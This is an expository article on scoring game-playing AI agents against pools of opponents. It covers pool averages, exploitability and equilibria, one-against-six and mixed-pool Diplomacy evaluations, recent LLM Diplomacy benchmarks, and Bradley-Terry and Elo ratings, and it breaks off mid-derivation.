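# Scoring Game-Playing AI Against a Mixed Pool of Opponents

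## What a score against other agents measures

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves based on what it observes. Researchers measure its strength by having it play against people, older programs or copies of itself. They usually report its average score over many games and rank agents by that number. In some games the best programs are so much stronger than people that only other programs can really test them, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues observed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018).

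An agent's score against other agents depends on who those agents are. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives the standard definition of a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function that takes one strategy per player and returns a payoff to each. A strategy here is a complete way of playing, so a whole program counts as one. The payoff is undefined if any player's strategy is missing, so "this agent scores 30%" means little without knowing who the other players were and how often each one played.

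### The payoff table and the pool score

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show everything at once. Two players choose at the same moment; rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and take three very simple agents that always make the same choice:

| Agent | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
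| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A payoff table has a row for each agent and a column for each opponent, and the entry u(i,j) is the average score of agent i against agent j. For real programs, researchers can't work out the entries from the rules of the game, so they play many games for each pairing and enter the average. Every entry therefore has some sampling error.

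To get from a row to a single number, choose a pool, meaning the collection of agents that supplies the players, and give each opponent j a weight w(j), the chance of meeting it. The weights add up to 1. The pool score of agent i is then the weighted average of its row:

s(i) = Σⱼ w(j) · u(i,j)

With equal weights, all three agents score 0. If a second rock player joins the pool, rock has weight 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Always paper then rises to +0.25, always scissors falls to −0.25, and always rock stays at 0. If the extra player plays scissors instead, always rock comes first, although the three agents play exactly as before.

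Real pools have the same effect, but it is harder to see. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses a pool of 43 tournament programs that play matches of 1,000 rounds. Against an opponent picked at random from the pool, a program that always plays rock averages about −610 points a match, and one that always plays scissors averages about −648. Rock and scissors are equivalent under the rules, so the 38-point gap has to come from the pool, and two of the pool's simplest programs explain most of it. One always plays rock, so always scissors loses 1,000 points to it and always rock ties. Another plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, so always rock beats it by about 400 points and always scissors roughly ties. Averaged over 43 opponents, these two programs alone put always rock about 33 points ahead.

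The table also shows non-transitivity: A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Such cycles also occur in Go. Balduzzi and colleagues examined results among the Go program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The version with a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat the version with a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. The policy version has the highest average win rate against its two opponents, at 65%, followed by the value version at 55% and Zen at 30%. The average therefore ranks the policy version above the value version, which usually beats it. Any other ranking would also contradict at least one head-to-head result, because the three results form a cycle.

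### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or set of opponents. The best response to a player who always plays rock is to always play paper. Always playing paper is also the best response to the pool with the extra rock player, where it scores +0.25 a round.

But an agent that always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who notices. An agent's exploitability is how much it loses per round to the opponent best suited to beat it. The agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. An agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, since an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. An agent that chooses each option with probability one third has an exploitability of 0.

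When both players choose that way, they are in a Nash equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) defines this as a list of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors is also a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In such games, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against anyone, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on each side. This is more or less the only case in which one can make a claim about an agent's results without listing its opponents.

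The guarantee sets a minimum expected score, and in rock-paper-scissors the one-third player can't exceed it. Its expected score is exactly 0 against every pool, so it ranks below a player that always chooses paper when the pool contains many rock players. Equilibrium play does better in more complicated games, because opponents make mistakes that lose them points even against a player who isn't looking for mistakes. Brown and Sandholm note that the programs that surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find an opponent's weaknesses.

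The guarantee fails outside two-player zero-sum games. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not cancel, so players can share interests. Wellman and colleagues use the textbook example of two people choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach they get 3 and 2, if both go to Stravinsky they get 2 and 3, and if they split up they get nothing. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium. But if one person plays their part in the Bach equilibrium and the other plays their part in the Stravinsky one, both get zero even though each followed an equilibrium strategy.

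Extra players cause the same trouble even when nobody's interests coincide so neatly. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which every player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly, so players who each work out one separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. *Securing Equal Share* (2024), a paper on games with several players in identical positions, argues more generally that with more than two players, equilibrium strategies become exploitable and give no meaningful guarantee against opponents who are not playing an equilibrium.

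More computing power does not help either. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example. An agent that learned to cooperate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not learn English, however long it trained, so it would be a poor partner for an English speaker.

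### No-press Diplomacy

Much of the work on mixed pools uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a great power in early twentieth-century Europe. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Players begin with three or four centres and as many units, build more units by taking centres, and win by holding a majority of 18. Each turn, they write their orders in secret and reveal them together. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that the game has no chance element. A unit can hold its ground, move, carry another unit across water, or support a neighbouring unit, including another player's. The game is designed so that winning without help is almost impossible. The no-press version bans messages, so players can signal only through their orders, according to *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). Researchers still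 use the game as a test, and *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a large language model to play it.

A player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole point. Many games end in an agreed draw, though, and then the point has to be divided. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, mostly use sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player with C(i) centres receives

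C(i)² / Σⱼ C(j)²

If four players survive with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the squares are 144, 100, 64 and 16, which add up to 324, so the scores are 44.4%, 30.9%, 19.8% and 4.9%. Squaring favours the leader compared with the other common system, an equal split among survivors, which would give each of them 25%.

Under either system, the seven scores in a game add up to 1. If the same agent plays all seven countries, its expected scores must also add up to 1, even though some countries are easier to play than others. If the agent's country is chosen at random, its expected score is therefore one seventh, or about 14.3%. This is the par score in Diplomacy, much as 50% is in a two-player game.

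With seven seats, a pair of agents no longer fixes a payoff. The pool score becomes an average over lineups, a lineup being the particular set of agents seated in one game:

s(i) = Σ_L w(L) · u(i,L)

Here L runs over the lineups that include agent i, w(L) is the chance of lineup L, and u(i,L) is agent i's average score in it. Wellman and colleagues give the number of possible lineups for n seats and k agents as the binomial coefficient "n + k − 1 choose n". For seven seats and eight agents that is 3,432, not counting the different ways to assign agents to countries. Researchers therefore sample lineups at random or put all the weight on one lineup, with a single copy of one agent among six copies of another.

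Gray and colleagues built such a one-against-six table, and three of their agents are enough to show the difficulty. Blueprint is an imitation agent that learned to copy recorded human moves. BRBot picks the order that would score best if everyone else played like Blueprint. SearchBot computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn.

| One copy of | among six Blueprints | among six BRBots | among six SearchBots |
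|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

BRBot was designed to play against Blueprint and does much better against it than SearchBot does, but it loses to SearchBot. A test could consist only of games against six Blueprints and games against six SearchBots. If SearchBot is given the par score of 14.3% against its own copies, BRBot ranks first when the Blueprint games make up more than about 16% of the total.

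In a game with more than two players, two agents can each score below par when outnumbered by the other. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's shortfall is the other's gain. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports an example with DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy entirely by playing against copies of itself. One DORA among six SearchBots averaged 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly against each other, at 7.5% and 3.2%. The likely explanation is a coordination problem like the one in Bach and Stravinsky. An attack and the order supporting it have to match exactly, and each run seems to have settled on its own habits about who does what.

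Exploitability can be measured in a seven-player game with a small change to the definition. Gray and colleagues give six seats to copies of the same agent and let the seventh player do whatever scores best. They measure how far that player's score rises above par, the score it would get by playing like the other six, and average the result over the seven countries. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game this large, so they trained an agent to exploit the other six and treated its score as a lower bound. It scored at least 54% against six Blueprints and at least 42% against six copies of a faster, weaker imitation of SearchBot. Subtracting par gives an exploitability of at least 40 and 28 points, respectively.

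Beating strong opponents does not prove that an agent is hard to exploit, even in two-player zero-sum games, where an unexploitable strategy exists in principle. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of DORA for a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria, and it averaged 87% over 26 games with top human players. An agent trained purely to exploit this version then won about 90% of its games against it.

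### The standard error

Any average over a finite number of games would come out slightly different on a second run. Papers indicate by how much with a standard error, usually printed after a ± sign:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores / √(number of independent games)

Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot in 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, where its average score was 26.6% ± 3.2%. Multiplying the standard error of 3.2 by the square root of 116 gives a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points for a single game, which is large because most games end either very well or very badly for a player. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary by chance if the same procedure were repeated with the same pool of opponents, so it doesn't account for the choice of pool.

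### Four ways to compare agents

Researchers still disagree about how to turn such results into a ranking, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) tests an equilibrium-based method against fitted ratings. One approach, used by Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, is to choose a pool, fill every seat from it at random and report the plain average. Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, instead fit one strength number to each agent, so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Balduzzi and colleagues compute a weight for each agent from the payoff table, as an equilibrium of a game whose moves are the agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) confirms that with this method, adding a clone, an agent that plays just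 like one already present, makes no difference. Lanctot and colleagues keep the average but also report how much the agent loses to the opponent it does worst against.

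## Averaging over a fixed mixed pool: the Diplomacy tests

The plain average is the simplest of the four methods and probably the easiest to defend. If a researcher can specify which opponents an agent will meet and how often, the average score over games drawn in those proportions estimates the agent's expected score against them, in the game's own points. The method doesn't assume that strength is a single number, so cycles in the payoff table don't distort the result. It also doesn't assume anything about how a game among five different programs relates to games between any two of them, because the researcher scores the five-program game directly.

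The method also doesn't require researchers to play every one of the thousands of possible lineups. Random draws sample them in the right proportions, and the standard error depends on the number of games played, not the number of possible lineups. Anyone who dislikes the pool can repeat the test with a different one.

### One agent against six copies of another

Before using mixed pools, Diplomacy researchers tested one copy of an agent against six copies of another. Jacob and colleagues interpret this test with an idea from evolutionary biology. In a population where everyone plays like agent B, each player averages the par score of 1/7. If a single newcomer who plays like agent A averages more than that, other players have a reason to copy it, and A can invade. If no newcomer can average more than 1/7, B is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

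Imitation agents are easy to invade by this test. Gray and colleagues found that SearchBot and BRBot both scored far above par among six Blueprints and among six copies of DipNet, the imitation agent from the 2019 paper *No Press Diplomacy*. Against the DipNet copies, SearchBot scored 51.1% and BRBot scored 67.3%. None of the four other agents in the test managed to invade a group of six SearchBots.

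However, that result covers only the invaders tried so far. Jacob and colleagues later put their own agent, piKL-HedgeBot, among six SearchBots. It averaged 16.6% ± 1.3%, slightly above par, with a search that used little compute, and 20.3% ± 1.4% with the same search settings as SearchBot.

Gray and colleagues also tested one human at a time against six copies of a program. The first- and second-place finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played 35 games per program, averaging 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against Blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. With each country they played their SearchBot games last, so any benefit from practice should have been greatest there. Thirty-five games is a small sample for a game this variable, but 5.7% is far below the 14.3%, or one seventh, expected of a player equal to the program.

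Six copies of one agent are also a convenient benchmark. Gray and colleagues tested successive changes to their imitation network against six copies of the original DipNet, and its score rose from par to about 20%. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked their agents during training by scoring them against six copies of HedgeBot, a search agent.

Some researchers also run the reverse test, with six copies of the new agent and one of the old. It shows whether a population of the new agent can resist the old one. The six copies share whatever the lone player fails to take, so each of them averages

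(1 − score of the lone player) / 6

One Blueprint playing against six SearchBots scored 0.9%, which leaves each SearchBot with an average of about 16.5%. If Blueprint had scored nothing, that average would have been 16.7%, only 2.4 points above the 14.3% that each of seven equal players would score. A lone agent's score can rise as high as 100%, so it is usually easier to interpret.

Both versions are limited by their use of identical opponents. Six copies of one program share its habits, including whom it supports and when, so the newcomer faces opponents that are unusually good at anticipating one another. The format also yields one score per ordered pair of agents. Eight agents need 56 tests, and a reader who wants a ranking has to decide how to combine the scores.

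### Drawing all seven players from a pool

Jacob and colleagues wanted to know how robust an agent is to a variety of other players. They put eight agents in a pool and filled each of the seven seats by drawing from it at random, with each agent equally likely to be picked.

Five of the eight came from earlier papers: DipNet, DipNet RL (a version trained further by reinforcement learning), Blueprint, BRBot and SearchBot. The other three were their own. IL Policy is a newer imitation agent. RMBot searches for an equilibrium on each turn in much the same way as SearchBot, but with better networks. The third, piKL-HedgeBot, also searches for an equilibrium, but it pays a penalty for straying from human play. For each player it considers up to 30 of the moves that the imitation network rates most likely, and it values a way of choosing among them, π, by

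expected score − λ · D(π, τ)

τ is the imitation network's way of choosing moves. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. With a very large λ the agent simply imitates people, and with λ at zero it ignores them and searches for the best score. The version in the pool used λ = 0.001, a mild penalty. For fairness, Jacob and colleagues included only one version of piKL-HedgeBot, with a single setting of λ, in each experiment.

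The researchers chose a mixture of human-like players, such as DipNet and Blueprint, and equilibrium players, such as SearchBot and RMBot, so that an agent had to handle both kinds to do well.

| Agent | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| piKL-HedgeBot | equilibrium search with a penalty for unhuman play | 32.9% ± 0.7% |
| RMBot | equilibrium search | 31.3% ± 0.7% |
| BRBot | best response to Blueprint | 16.1% ± 0.6% |
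| SearchBot | equilibrium search with older networks | 13.4% ± 0.5% |
| IL Policy | imitation | 7.9% ± 0.4% |
| Blueprint | imitation | 4.9% ± 0.3% |
| DipNet RL | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4.7% ± 0.3% |
| DipNet | imitation | 3.7% ± 0.3% |

The two newest search agents are far ahead of all the others, but the order between them is less certain. Their 1.6-point gap is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, even if we treat the two scores as independent. The scores are not quite independent, because the two agents often played in the same games and took points from each other.

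All of these numbers are relative, and the arithmetic shows why. Each game shares out one point among seven seats, so the average seat earns 1/7. If each of the eight agents is equally likely to fill any seat, their expected scores must satisfy

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / 8 = 1/7

The eight scores should therefore add up to 8/7, or 114.3%. The published scores add up to 114.9%, a difference that rounding and slightly uneven draws can explain. Because the total is fixed, one agent's score can rise only if another's falls. SearchBot scored well above par against people but only 13.4% here, because this pool included two stronger programs. If Jacob and colleagues had replaced the three weakest agents with strong ones, piKL-HedgeBot's score would almost certainly have dropped, even if it played the same way.

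### What the mixed pool adds

One could suspect that a mixed pool merely averages the one-against-six results. The case of SearchBot and piKL-HedgeBot suggests otherwise. Jacob and colleagues also ran piKL-HedgeBot through the older format, with the cheap search settings that they used in the pool, and it came out about level with SearchBot:

| One copy of | among six DipNets | among six DipNet RLs | among six Blueprints | among six BRBots | in the mixed pool |
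|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 35.2% | 52.7% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| piKL-HedgeBot | 54.8% | 31.4% | 50.3% | 19.2% | 32.9% |

Each agent leads in two of the four one-against-six columns, by margins of two to four points. In the mixed pool, piKL-HedgeBot scores more than twice as much as the other agent.

Part of the explanation is probably that weak opponents lose points to whichever player is there to take them. One SearchBot among six Blueprints has no competition for their supply centres. In the mixed pool, the chance that a given SearchBot shares the board with at least one piKL-HedgeBot or RMBot is 1 − (6/8)⁶, or 82%. SearchBot then has to compete for the weak players' centres, and a score against six Blueprints gives little information about how well it does that. The pool also hardly ever produces a one-against-six lineup, since the chance that the other six seats all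 go to copies of a single program is 1 in 32,768. The two formats therefore sample almost entirely different games, so their results can disagree and both be correct.

BRBot shows a drawback of the mixed format. It finished above SearchBot in the pool, although SearchBot does better when the two meet directly. Half of the pool consists of imitation agents or an agent that started as one, and BRBot is designed specifically to exploit such players, so its average score rises in proportion to their share of the pool. That weighting is right if half of the agent's future opponents will be imitators, but otherwise BRBot's rank is a result of which agents happened to be in the pool.

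### The Diplodocus test, step by step

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues, a team that included most of the same researchers, developed the method further to test Diplodocus. This agent learns by self-play while a penalty like piKL-HedgeBot's keeps it close to human habits. Its two versions, Low and High, differ in how strongly the penalty acts during training.

They give three reasons for not relying on head-to-head matches against an earlier version. The first is non-transitivity: an agent built to exploit imitators may do very well against them but less well against everyone else. The second is the DORA problem, in which two equally good agents fail to understand each other. The third is that they had noticed many agents' results varied a good deal from one search-based opponent to another.

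Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose eight baselines and keep them fixed.
2. Add the tested agent, which makes nine.
3. Fill each of the seven seats by drawing one of the nine at random. The draws are with replacement, so one agent can hold several seats.
4. Discard the game if the tested agent holds no seat.
5. Use 1,000 games to compute the tested agent's average score.
6. For the next agent, start again with the same eight baselines.

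The eight baselines were:

- one agent that picks its best move for the current turn on the assumption that everyone else plays like an imitation agent;
- two agents that search for an equilibrium by SearchBot's method, using imitation networks trained on different subsets of the data;
- four agents that search with a penalty for leaving human play, using imitation networks with various training data and designs;
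- one agent that searches in the same penalised way, but with networks trained by self-play under a fairly strong penalty.

The last five use the same planning algorithm as Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues call the pool a suite of human-like agents, so they meant it to test how well an agent does among players who behave roughly like people.

The sixth step is the main departure from Jacob and colleagues, who put all their new agents into one shared pool. In a shared pool, each new entrant changes every agent's score. With separate tests, each tested agent faces the same eight baselines and never plays the other tested agents. Another team with access to the baselines could test an eleventh agent and compare it with the first ten without replaying the earlier games. The tested agents' scores also no longer have to average 1/7, because that rule applies within each test, to the tested agent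 and the eight baselines together.

| Tested agent | Type | Score against the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with a human-play penalty | 29% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with a human-play penalty | 28% ± 1% |
| DNVI-NPU | self-play from a human start, with a curb on drift | 20% ± 1% |
| BRBot | best response to an imitation agent | 18% ± 1% |
| DNVI | self-play from a human start | 15% ± 1% |
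| HedgeBot | equilibrium search with human-trained networks | 14% ± 1% |
| DORA | self-play from scratch | 13% ± 1% |
| FPPI-2 | self-play built on best responses | 9% ± 1% |
| SearchBot | equilibrium search with older networks | 7% ± 1% |
| SL | imitation | 6% ± 1% |

This BRBot is a new program trained with the same machinery as Diplodocus, not the BRBot of Gray and colleagues. DNVI is a version of DORA whose networks start out imitating human play. DNVI-NPU also keeps the network that proposes moves out of the self-play loop, so that the agent's play drifts less from human play. FPPI-2 and SL come from the 2020 work on best response policy iteration.

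The two Diplodocus agents have a reliable lead, since Diplodocus-Low scored nine points above DNVI-NPU, more than six times the standard error of the difference. The scores are too close to rank the two Diplodocus versions against each other, and they give little basis for ranking DNVI, HedgeBot and DORA.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained the top seven agents with identical network architectures, but ran the bottom three, FPPI-2, SearchBot and SL, as originally released. HedgeBot is essentially SearchBot with newer networks and a different equilibrium-finding algorithm, and its score of 14% is twice SearchBot's. Some of the gap between the top and bottom agents therefore comes from better networks rather than the training method, and the table doesn't show how much.

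The results do fit the idea that human-like habits help agents score well among human-like players. Scores rise from 13% for DORA to 15% for DNVI and 20% for DNVI-NPU as training ties the agents more closely to human play, and the two Diplodocus agents score eight or nine points higher still. In the team's later tournament against people, the Diplodocus agents again did better than BRBot and DORA.

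### How often the tested agent meets itself

Agents are drawn with replacement, so the tested agent is one of nine equally likely candidates for each of the seven seats. It is absent from all seven with probability (8/9)⁷, or 43.8%, and therefore appears in 56.2% of draws.

Over all draws it fills 7/9 of a seat on average. Discarding the games without it raises the average to

(7/9) / 0.562 ≈ 1.39 seats

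The tested agent fills exactly one seat with probability 7 · (1/9) · (8/9)⁶, or in 38.4% of all draws, which is 68.3% of the games that count. In the remaining 31.7%, it plays against at least one copy of itself.

| Seats held by the tested agent | Share of all draws | Share of games kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.8% | – |
| one | 38.4% | 68.3% |
| two | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| three or more | 3.4% | 6.1% |

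A "score against the pool" is thus partly a score against copies of the same agent. This can help or hurt, depending on the agent. Two copies of a strong agent have to split the score, so they can't average more than 50% each. But copies can also interpret each other's support orders, which could be an advantage for an agent with unusual habits.

In describing the protocol, Bakhtin and colleagues do not specify how they averaged the scores when several copies of the agent played in one game. There are at least two natural ways to do it. One is to pool all the seats and divide the agent's total points by the number of seats it held. The other is to average the copies within each game and then average over games. Games with several copies get 51% of the weight under the first method but only 32% under the second.

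In an extreme case, where an agent is so strong that one of its copies always wins the whole point, the two methods differ by 11 points. Pooling the seats gives the agent 72%, since the point is spread over 1.39 seats on average, while averaging game by game gives it 83%. For realistic agents the gap is smaller but not always negligible. An agent that averages 32% when it is the only copy in a game and 24% per copy when there are several would score 27.9% by pooling and 29.5% by averaging game by game. That difference of 1.6 points is larger than the standard error in the table. Anyone adding an agent to the table would therefore need to know which method to use, although the difference is too small to overturn Diplodocus-Low's nine-point lead.

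If the scores are seat averages, the calculation also shows that Diplodocus-Low took about 40% of the points in its games with its 1.39 seats, while the baselines averaged about 10.7% per seat. The same baselines averaged about 16.3% per seat when SL was the tested agent.

It is also unclear whether the 1,000 games include the discarded ones. If they do, only about 560 games contribute to each score. The printed errors are consistent with either count. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of about 34 points, as they did in SearchBot's games against people, the standard error would be 1.1 points with 1,000 games and 1.4 with 560, both of which round to 1%.

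### Diplomacy tests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent tests went back to a single kind of opponent instead of using the mixed pool.

*DipLLM* reports its main results as performance "in a population of various agents", but the games were one-against-six. The researchers picked two agents at random from the population, gave one of them a single country and gave the other six countries to copies of the second. Their fine-tuned language model averaged 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, the negotiating agent that Meta built in 2022. DNVI scored 6.6%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%.

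The five scores average 11.6%, so the researchers could not have drawn all seven seats evenly from the five agents, which would give an average of about 14.3%. One-against-six games don't constrain the average this way, because the six copies receive whatever share of the score the lone agent doesn't. In a second set of results, against general-purpose language models, DipLLM scored 60.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%, for an average of 23.8%. DipLLM's score rose from 23.0% to 60.7% because its opponents changed.

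Two other choices affect what the main comparison means. To save time, the researchers switched off equilibrium search for every agent, although Cicero, DNVI and DORA owe much of their strength to it. In a separate test against six Ciceros with search switched on, DipLLM still won more than a seventh of the games. The researchers also removed two weak language-model agents from the population after seeing their pairwise results. Their aim of keeping the opposition competitive was sensible, but it meant they chose the pool partly on the basis of results.

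The scoring also seems to differ from that in the earlier papers. Against the language models, DipLLM won 69.7% of its games but scored only 60.7%, which is impossible if a win earns the whole point. The DipLLM paper apparently applied the sum-of-squares formula to won games too.

The error figures in *DipLLM* are also hard to interpret. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the standard error depends only on its frequency and the number of games. In the main results, DipLLM survived without winning in 50.3% ± 0.7% of games, which implies roughly 5,000 games. It lost all its centres in 27.4% ± 0.1% of games, which implies roughly 200,000. Both figures can't be standard errors over individual games from the same set. Perhaps the researchers computed them from a few batches, but they don't give the number of games in their description of the test.

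Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) simplified the opposition further in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They built a harness, software that describes the board in text and passes orders back to the game, so that any language model can play full-press Diplomacy (the version with messages) without special training. In their benchmark, the tested model always plays France, and Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, always plays the other six countries. Each tested model plays 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and the games stop in 1925 at the latest.

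They use their own score:

last year alive + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, if the model wins)

The published values imply that years are counted from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with ten centres gets 25 + 10 = 35, one eliminated in 1910 gets 10, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Survival alone earns a lot of points. The seven players' scores don't add up to a constant, so this scale has no par.

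OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 ± 3.1, and Google's gemma-3-12b came last of twelve with 29.4 ± 1.0. The benchmark clearly separates the top from the bottom, but it does not separate the top six models, whose scores all lie between 38.1 and 41.2 with error figures of 2.5 to 3.7. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and suggest longer games or more of them. The obstacle is cost, since testing one model took between $15 and $250.

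Duffy and colleagues fixed the country and the opponents to reduce variance, which they had to do somehow with only 20 games per model. As a result, the score describes only how well a model plays France against six copies of one small model. They list these limits themselves, and two of their other findings suggest that the limits matter. When they banned messages, o3's lead over the runner-up, Kimi-K2, grew from 0.65 points, well within chance, to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). They also describe two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved very differently against different opponents. Against an Italy played by Devstral-Small, it issued threats, won concessions and then invaded anyway. As Turkey against a Russia played by o3, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire despite having a defensible position, and was later eliminated. Two games are weak evidence, but a benchmark with only Devstral-Small as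 the opponent could never show the second pattern.

*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) continues the same habit, using GPT-5.4 as the opponent model in Diplomacy. It breaks the results down by country, which at least avoids relying on France alone. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) trains language models to negotiate more like people, but states that it did not test whether the models then win more games.

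Random mixed lineups are also used outside Diplomacy. In *Agent Island* (2026), each game has seven randomly selected AI players under anonymous names. They vote out one player in each of the first five rounds, and the eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain. *Agent Island* draws its players much as Jacob and colleagues did, but scores them differently, by fitting a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each player a strength number chosen to account for the order in which players finish.

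## Fitting a rating that allows for the strength of opponents

A plain average compares players fairly only if they all face the same opponents. The Diplodocus test gave every tested agent the same eight baselines, but this is often impossible because new agents arrive after old ones have retired, some matches take too many resources to play in bulk, and people choose their own opponents. Supporters of fitted ratings argue for replacing the average in these cases with an estimate of strength that accounts for who the opponents were.

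A raw average can rank a better agent below a worse one if the better agent plays stronger opponents. Suppose agent B beats agent A in 64% of games. A scores 76% against a weak opponent and 15% against a strong one, while B scores 85% and 24%. If A plays 90 of its 100 games against the weak opponent and B plays 90 of its 100 against the strong one, A averages 70% and B averages 30%.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

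The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 analysis of competitive chess, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). It gives each agent one number, its strength r, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

When two players have equal strengths, each has a predicted score of 50%. Predictions depend only on the difference between the players' strengths, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change them. A draw usually counts as half a win.

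The model's main assumption is that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This rule excludes cycles, but it also excludes many sets of results that rank the players consistently, such as one in which A beats C at only 4 to 1.

Elo ratings use the same formula with larger numbers. Multiplying r by 400/ln 10, or about 174, makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of 10 to 1:

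| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Chess federations and gaming sites update ratings after each game. The winner gains K × (1 − the winner's expected score) points, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. Balduzzi and colleagues note that Arpad Elo's original rule corresponds to K = 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player rated 200 points below an opponent gains about 24 points by winning and drops about 8 by losing. Updating after each game suits people, whose strength changes. For programs that stay the same, researchers can instead fit all the ratings together, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. The order of the games then doesn't affect the ratings.

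### What a rating corrects

In the opening example, ratings of 0 for the weak opponent, 200 for A, 300 for B and 500 for the strong opponent reproduce every percentage. With enough games, the fit therefore gives these ratings, and correctly ranks B above A, no matter how A and B divide their games between the two opponents.

The same formula can absorb an advantage from moving first or from playing a particular side. Adding a constant h to the first player's strength gives

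P(i beats j when i moves first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j) + h)))

The first player's advantage can be large. In Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games between language models. Between equal players, that win rate would correspond to an advantage of about 82 Elo points. Playing each pairing equally often in both orders also removes most of the resulting bias, without an extra term in the rating model.

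A rating can also compare agents that have never played each other, through the opponents they share. It can be converted back into an average as well. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* defines a "round-robin winning percentage" as the share of games a team would be expected to win if it played every other team equally often. This is an estimate of a pool score with equal weights, although most of the games were never played.

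If one agent wins every game, no finite rating fits it best, because raising its rating always makes the results more probable. Software usually prevents this by adding a small penalty on extreme ratings or a few imaginary results.

### Why a balanced schedule gives the same order

A rating corrects for differences in the strength of the agents' opponents. If all the agents face equal opposition, the fitted ratings provably rank them in the same order as their average scores.

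Let n(i,j) be the number of games between agents i and j, and p(i,j) agent i's average score in them, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. The logarithm of the probability of all the results is, up to a constant,

Σ n(i,j) · [p(i,j) ln P(i,j) + (1 − p(i,j)) ln(1 − P(i,j))]

where the sum runs over pairs and P(i,j) is the model's prediction. At the best fit, a small change in any one rating makes no difference to first order. Differentiating with respect to r(i) gives

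Σⱼ n(i,j) · p(i,j) = Σⱼ n(i,j) · P(i,j)

Each agent's observed total therefore equals its predicted total. Balduzzi and colleagues prove this for the case in which every pair counts equally.

Now let everyone play everyone else equally often, so that n(i,j) cancels. Add 1/2 to both sides, as though each agent had also drawn a game with itself. The right-hand side becomes

F(r(i)) = Σⱼ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

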